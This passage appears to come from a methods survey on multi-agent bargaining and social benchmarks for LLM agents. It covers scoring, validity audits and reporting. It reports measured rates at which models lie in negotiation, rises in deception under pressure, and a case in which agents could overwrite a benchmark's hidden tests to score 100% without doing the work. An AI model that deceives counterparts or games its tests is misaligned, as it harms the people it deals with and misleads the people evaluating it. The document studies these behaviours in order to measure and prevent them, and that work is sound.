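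They may not be a fair guide, because B might lie only to the toughest buyers. Designers can rerun the same castings with a rule, known to both sides, that only the harness can announce rival offers. If B then averages 0.4 and A still averages 0.6, B's earlier score depended on the lies. Designers need a separate count of lies to know that they should run this test.

Deception can be common and still differ widely between models. *PieArena* reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only single digits to roughly the low teens for xAI's models. More lying doesn't necessarily bring better results. When *Evolving Deception* (2026) gave bidding agents explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5's density of deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates didn't improve. A model's win rate is therefore not evidence of whether it lied.

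#### Lies, mistakes and misleading opinions

An agent that states something false may be mistaken rather than lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore first asks the model about the relevant facts in a neutral setting. Only cases in which it knows the truth are used in the deception test, where the agent serves a customer who is owed something. A GPT-5.1 judge then records whether the agent made a false claim, its exact words, whether the customer noticed, and whether the agent disclosed the option it owed. In seven of the eight types of case, a lie counts as successful only if the customer misses it and the agent withholds what it owes. Recording these results separately distinguishes an honest agent from one that lies unsuccessfully, which a measure of successful deception alone would not do.

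*DecepEval* (2026) tests whether models deceive more when circumstances encourage it. Each of its 1,532 cases has a neutral version and one that adds an inducement, such as pressure on the agent or an incentive to deceive. It tested nine frontier models, and the inducements increased deception even among those that rarely deceived in the neutral version. Because an agent that is honest under ordinary conditions may still deceive under pressure, a bargaining benchmark could run the chair sale twice, once with an ordinary goal and once with a seller who will lose its job if the price is below $85.

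Other statements mislead without being plainly false. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller whose limit is $1.29 offers the goods at $1.95 and calls this a fair price. The buyer doesn't know that the offer is 51% above the seller's limit. Whether the seller lied depends on what "fair" means. The study uses a judge that knows both sides' private information, and it scores honesty and credulity separately from the money each side makes. Credulity matters because a seller gains nothing from a lie the buyer doesn't believe.

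#### Deception that the role requires

Some benchmarks reward deception because they assign it as part of a role. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each character a style of handling information, which can be honesty, withholding, exaggeration, suppression or deception. One set of scores measures how well the agent plays its character, and another measures how well it responds to the others and reaches its social goal. The seven models averaged 94.4 on the first and 57.4 on the second, so playing the character was much easier than responding well and reaching the goal.

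GPT-5.4 had the lowest score for playing its part, 86.4, even though it was one of the three judges. Wan and colleagues found that it often chose a milder response where the character called for confrontation or strategy, and they suggest safety training may be the cause. The same restraint would count in its favor in a test of conduct. A benchmark therefore has to state whether a role permits deception before anyone can interpret its score as good or bad behavior.

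### Basing conduct scores on checkable events

Many researchers would rather leave conduct out of the score. People disagree about when hard bargaining becomes bullying, and model judges have their own biases. An agent can also try to impress the judge by apologizing often, praising fairness and giving noble reasons for selfish moves. Training on a score that rewards this behavior will produce more of it.

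These are good reasons to distrust a general rating of ethics from 1 to 10, but much weaker reasons to distrust scores based on specific events that a reader can find in the trajectory. The fact table that designers write to specify what each agent knows also supplies much of the evidence for these events.

| Conduct | Event to record in the chair sale | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The seller reports a rival offer that doesn't exist | Opinions, such as "a fair price" |
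| Pressure | The seller invents a deadline, or threatens harm if the buyer refuses | Firm language about a real deadline |
| Withholding | The buyer asks about damage, and the seller hides the repaired leg | Whether the seller should have mentioned it unasked |
| Breaking a promise | The seller agrees to hold the chair until noon and sells it at ten | Promises with vague conditions |

To score withholding, the designers have to decide in advance what an agent must disclose. A seller may reasonably keep its $70 limit secret, and a benchmark that punished this would punish bargaining. The repair is different because it affects what the buyer is getting. With a rule such as "answer direct questions about the chair's condition truthfully", both the agent and the scorer can tell when withholding is a violation.

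A model can still help find the events if it quotes the message and names the fact the message contradicts. People can then check a sample quickly. A false claim is still false when it is worded politely, so the agent gains little by trying to impress the judge.

A seller can still gain by misleading the buyer with true statements. A seller who says that "someone else came to look at the chair" may be describing a neighbor who had no interest in buying it. A list of false claims would miss this, and an agent trained to avoid the claims on the list might learn to mislead this way more often. To check for this, evaluators can ask the buyer after the sale what it believes about rival offers and the chair's condition. If buyers hold more false beliefs after dealing with one seller than after dealing with another, the first seller's messages are worth reading more closely, even if each sentence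 is true.

The conduct score should stay separate from the payoff, because if the two are combined with fixed weights, a large enough profit can offset a lie. If a seller closes 90 of 100 possible deals and tells a recorded lie in 25 of those 90, the report can state that the seller closed 90% of possible deals and closed 65% without a recorded lie. Xie and colleagues add that deception measures should be used only as warnings, not as training targets, since developers could use the same numbers to train a model to lie better.

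## Testing the settings and reporting them

A count of recorded lies, like any other score, describes the benchmark the software ran, which may differ from the one the paper describes. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Pechon-Elkins and Chun document how large that difference can be. They compared the first release of their own study with the raw transcripts of its 1,855 games among seven models, and withdrew several of its main conclusions.

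### A benchmark that differed from its description

The models played four games and an auction. In the bluffing game, each player privately received a number from 1 to 6, claimed that number or a higher one, and decided how high the other player's claim had to be before challenging it. Another game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages between rounds.

The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per reply. Some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, and the harness filled in a move without flagging it. Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi K2 was the worst affected.

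| Game | Move the software filled in | Share of Kimi K2's moves | How the model appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1, and challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% | As a player who never bluffs |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | As a shrewd and selfish strategist |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | 88.8% | As a perfect bidder, since half the value is the equilibrium bid |

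The first release had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". The errors also distorted other models' ratings. In the bluffing game, wins over models that were not really playing raised their opponents' ratings by 43 to 176 points, so deleting only the non-playing models' scores would not have corrected the ranking.

The rules also differed from the text. The first release described prisoner's dilemma matches of random length, from 7 to 15 rounds, in which players knew the upper limit. But every match lasted 15 rounds, and the prompts showed only the current round number. The first release had compared cooperation with what theory predicts when players know which round is the last, but these players did not know.

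In the bluffing game, the text described payoffs that the software did not use. From those payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated that players with a number of 3 or less should bluff 34% of the time. The recorded rate in the last two rounds was 34.4%, but the match was a coincidence, because the calculation used the wrong payoffs and the recorded rate included filled-in moves. For the game that ran, they found an equilibrium in which such players bluff 67% of the time. Without the filled-in moves, the models' rate in those two rounds was 51.5%.

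The corrected analysis also doesn't support two other findings from the first release. The first was a correlation of −0.95 between models' ratings for bluffing and for predicting a partner's confidence. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games, and their correlation is −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85, which is too wide to show whether the ratings are related. The second was that rewording the rules eliminated bluffing. The analysis code read each game's history from a log field that was empty for the reworded prompts, and it reported the missing data as a bluffing rate of 0%. After correction, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rises from 8% with the original wording to 65–67% with the new wordings, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stays near 59%.

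### Checks before and after the runs

Pechon-Elkins and Chun now publish a validity mask, which labels each move by whether the recorded action matches the one in the raw reply. They drop a model from a game's ratings if fewer than half of its moves are valid. The valid moves may still be a biased sample, because a model is probably more likely to run out of tokens on difficult turns. Reports should therefore give the share of invalid moves beside the score, and rerunning the games with a higher token limit is better than any correction.

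Designers also have to decide whether a failed reply counts against the agent. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), a software library for running multi-agent benchmarks, separates the agent's errors from failures of the environment or the simulated user, and excludes those failures from scoring. An empty reply caused by the benchmark's own token limit doesn't fit clearly into either category. It seems fair to count it against the agent only if working within that limit is part of the test.

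Logging every prompt exactly as the model receives it would have exposed the undisclosed horizon, because anyone who read a few prompts could see that they never mentioned an upper limit. Published transcripts let outsiders recalculate the scores. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have released their transcripts and masks, but not yet their correction code.

Designers can easily catch mismatched payoffs before any model plays by running scripted episodes through the harness and comparing its scores with ones they have worked out by hand. In the chair sale, for example, a buyer who pays $95 should score −0.25.

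Running an agent that never replies is another useful test. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In 38% of those tasks the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking records stay unchanged. The silent agent passed all of these and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. A silent agent would also pass the impossible chair sales if the harness treated running out of time as walking away.

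### Changing one setting, or two

To measure what a setting does, researchers can run the same scenarios, castings and counterparts twice and change only that setting. Matching the castings makes the comparison more precise because an easy scenario raises both scores. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and matched scores have a correlation of r, the average difference over n pairs has a standard error of

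σ√(2(1 − r)/n)

With σ = 0.3, r = 0.6 and 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.027. Without matching it would be 0.042, and reducing it to 0.027 would take 250 episodes per condition instead of 100.

Changing one setting at a time can mislead when its effect depends on another setting. Emde and colleagues tested every combination of three models and three frameworks (software libraries for building agents) on three benchmarks. The scores below are the percentage of goals achieved on two sets of tasks from one of the benchmarks, in which teams of agents handle business requests.

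| Tasks | Model | smolagents framework | LlamaIndex framework | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 59.5 | −30.9 |
| Travel | GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 71.0 | +11.2 |
| Mortgage | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 76.7 | −8.9 |
| Mortgage | GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 76.7 | −9.1 |

On the mortgage tasks, changing the framework lowers both models' scores by about nine points, so testing it with one model would have been enough. On the travel tasks, it reverses which model scores higher. The transcripts show that this is partly because the smolagents framework requires a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep asking the user for clarification. The benchmark allowed five such questions, and the model misread the error message it received after that and repeated its request up to 23 times. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores in this experiment are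 noisy. On average, though, switching frameworks changed scores almost as much as switching between these similarly priced models. The average gap between best and worst was 12.4 points across frameworks and 14.2 across models.

A comparison can also change more than the factor it is meant to test. In the rewording test by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and only the new prompts listed the claims the player could make in each round. The jump in GPT-4o-mini's bluffing could come from either difference or from removing the story around the game. Testing every combination of the three differences would take 2³ = 8 prompts, an experiment Pechon-Elkins and Chun say they have not run.

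### Replaying from a saved point

Two runs of the same episode diverge by chance, even with identical settings. Researchers can save an episode partway through and replay it from that point, which removes differences that arise before the change being tested. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether an agent's wording affects how others treat it.

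One study used a seven-player version of Werewolf in which an agent first chose the content of a message in a fixed form, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1. A model then put the message into words, which were all the other players saw. The researchers could therefore simplify or enrich the vocabulary, or make the message blunter or friendlier, while trying to keep the content the same. Software checked the names, roles and actions in each rewritten message, and a second model checked the reasons. If two rewrites failed these checks, the players received the original wording.

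Li and colleagues played 30 games and saved the state at the start of each day. For each living player in turn, they then replayed the day with that player's messages rewritten, which gave 289 combinations of player and day. They replayed each combination five times in the vocabulary experiment and ten times in the politeness experiment, for a total of 4,335 replays.

Some of these replays were controls with no rewriting. The model that played the game doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, and even in the controls, 14–16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. Without the controls, this variation would have looked like an effect of the wording.

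The table shows how many more votes changed in one condition than in another, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Extra votes changed |
|---|---|
| Simple vocabulary against a neutral paraphrase | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.3) |
| Rich vocabulary against a neutral paraphrase | +3.9 (1.2 to 6.5) |
| Simple vocabulary against unchanged wording | +2.1 (−0.7 to 4.8) |
| Rich vocabulary against unchanged wording | +1.8 (−0.8 to 4.6) |
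| Neutral paraphrase against unchanged wording | −2.1 (−4.5 to 0.2) |

None of the differences remained significant after a correction for the experiment's 15 tests. About half of each gap in the first two rows arises because the neutral paraphrases happened to change fewer votes than unchanged wording did. Politeness also had no reliable effect on votes.

The null result is stronger for trust than for votes. Players rated one another from 1 to 10, and even at the edge of the intervals, no kind of rewriting made a difference of more than about 0.03 points to how far those ratings moved. The intervals for votes are wide enough to allow a modest effect of vocabulary.

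The study also used one model for every role, and each replay covers only a single day, so it would miss a bias that builds up over a game. The claim that content stayed fixed is less secure for politeness, because the two researchers who checked a sample of those messages agreed only slightly better than chance on whether the meaning had stayed the same.

Replays suit settings that can change partway through. Designers could save the chair sale after four turns and continue it with either the full transcript or only the last two messages in view. They can't test an announced horizon this way, because the announcement might have changed the first four turns.

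### How much information the episodes carry

Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the 30 games rather than the 4,335 replays, because replays of the same game have a lot in common. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. SOTOPIA has 450 episodes, made from 90 scenarios with five castings each, but some scenarios are easier than others, so scores from the same scenario tend to be similar.

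Suppose two scores from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, a figure assumed here for illustration. The design effect, the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average, is then

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

and the 450 episodes carry about as much information as 450/2.2 ≈ 205 independent ones. This is the same calculation as for chains of linked episodes, with scenarios in place of chains.

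| Scenarios | Castings per scenario | Episodes | Design effect | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 450 | 2.2 | 205 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 3.7 | 243 |
| 180 | 5 | 900 | 2.2 | 409 |
| 450 | 1 | 450 | 1.0 | 450 |

Doubling the number of scenarios doubles the information, while doubling the castings adds little. Writing a good scenario takes more work than drawing another pair of characters, which may be why benchmarks tend to add castings instead. When two agents play the same scenarios, much of the difference in difficulty cancels out, and the relevant correlation is between their score differences. Researchers can estimate this correlation from their own results and should resample whole scenarios when they calculate confidence intervals.

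### Cards, checklists and logs

The simulation card that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 follows the model card, a short standard description that developers publish with a model. It has five parts:

- the details of the simulation, including the number and type of agents, what each can know about the others, whether people take part, and features such as memory
- the intended use
- the metrics, which can cover realism, goal achievement, and respect for social norms and safety
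- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Zhou and colleagues also ask researchers to justify how much the agents know about one another. The card, which they call a starting point, has no separate entries for casting, turn-taking or stopping rules. Xuan and colleagues would add how designers choose starting states, what is random, and what resets between runs.

A card also contains only what the people who fill it in believe about their settings. Before their audit, Pechon-Elkins and Chun would presumably have entered a random horizon of 7 to 15 rounds in good faith. It would be safer for software to fill in as much of the card as possible from the configuration that ran.

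Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist for deciding whether a benchmark's results mean what they seem to mean. It covers task validity (an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (a passing score means real success) and reporting. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting.

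The items concern agents that finish tasks with tools, but many also apply to social benchmarks. In a sales benchmark, clearing all data between tasks means clearing an agent's memory between sales. The automatic solver that proves the tasks are possible can be a script that knows both sides' limits, closes every possible sale and walks away from the rest. The reporting items include releasing the data and the harness, giving evidence of how much known flaws affect the scores, and comparing results with suitable baselines.

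For each episode, *MASEval* can store every agent's own message history, the models' inputs and outputs, tool calls, token use, retries by simulated users, and the configuration. It also saves the version of the code and of each software package. These records would have made the empty replies much easier to find. Emde and colleagues have tested the library with at most five agents.

### A completed card for the chair sale

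The card below describes a full benchmark built on the chair sale. It has 100 versions of the sale with different goods and limits, and in 25 of them no price suits both sides. With two roles, ten counterparts and three repeats, each agent plays 6,000 episodes.

| Setting | Value | Control condition | Claim it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | One buyer and one seller, both AI agents | A sample of sales with people as counterparts | Dealing with AI agents, and with people only if the ranking holds |
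| Roles | The agent buys in half the episodes and sells in half, with no personas | A reference model playing both sides | Skill as a buyer and as a seller, reported separately |
| Information | Each side knows its own limit, and only the seller knows of any damage | Both sides see both limits | Bargaining without knowing the other side's limit |
| Goals and constraints | Stay within the limit, get a good price, and answer direct questions about condition truthfully | A script that knows both limits | Telling possible sales from impossible ones |
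| Counterparts | Six core agents (four open-weight models and two scripts) and four held-out models, all with recorded versions and prompts | The core and held-out averages side by side | Dealing with the core agents, and with similar strangers if the averages agree |
| Turn protocol | Strict alternation, with each side opening half the time | The same castings with the other side opening | Making and answering offers, but not timing or interrupting |
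| Memory | The full transcript of the current sale, then a reset | Chains of five sales with the same partner | First meetings only |
| Stopping rule | Both confirm a price, one side leaves, or 20 turns pass; the prompt states the cap | A 40-turn cap, also stated | Results within 20 turns |
| Scoring | Share of the surplus, correct endings and recorded false claims, each reported separately | A silent agent, one that accepts every offer, and a human check of 100 transcripts | Bargaining results and these forms of conduct, but not honesty in general |
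| Harness | Recorded code version and token limit; two retries, then "no reply" | Scores recalculated from the raw transcripts | The agent's performance in this harness |

A result might then read: "In first meetings with six known counterparts, the agent captured 55% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller within 20 alternating turns, and it walked away from 90% of the sales that had no acceptable price." This is longer than a leaderboard entry, but readers can see which conditions the result covers.

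The controls can also justify a broader claim. If the buyer's share stays at 55% when the cap is raised from 20 turns to 40, the designers have some reason to stop emphasizing the 20-turn limit. If the share rises to 70%, they still need to state the limit when they report the result.

Running every control in full would cost too much. A control on 20 of the scenarios, with both roles, the six core counterparts and one repeat, takes 240 episodes. Five controls of that size increase the number of episodes by 1,200, or 20%. Chains of sales and sessions with people cost more, so designers might run them only when they want to make the broader claim.

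### Publishing the settings without giving away the test

A complete card also helps developers train for the test. With a question set, the main danger is that a model has seen the answers. Xuan and colleagues point out that in an interactive benchmark, an agent can instead learn how to behave by picking up the habits of a simulated user, the templates behind the tasks or the preferences of the judge. For example, a buyer may keep refusing offers because a scripted seller always gives way.

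Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found theirs by going back to raw transcripts, and a private benchmark with the same faults could go on producing believable rankings for years. Agents may still be able to reach hidden files, too. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with trivial ones and score 100% without doing the work. Similarly, a bargaining agent with access to the harness's files could look up the seller's limit.

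The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because readers need the rules to interpret a score, whereas training for the test depends mostly on the particular cases. Designers can publish the card, the harness, the scoring code, the core counterparts and a set of example scenarios. They can withhold the current limits and the held-out counterparts, let an independent auditor inspect them, and release them with the transcripts once new ones replace them. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld files at the start lets readers confirm later that nobody altered them. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend combining open release with measures against contamination. Xuan and colleagues suggest using private or regularly refreshed tests and looking more closely at suspiciously efficient transcripts.

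Fresh scenarios also help estimate how much familiarity raises scores. Suppose a new agent scores 0.62 on the published scenarios and 0.50 on fresh ones, while agents built before the release score 0.52 and 0.50. The published scenarios are then about 0.02 easier, and the other 0.10 of the new agent's 0.12 gap probably comes from training on them or on something very similar.
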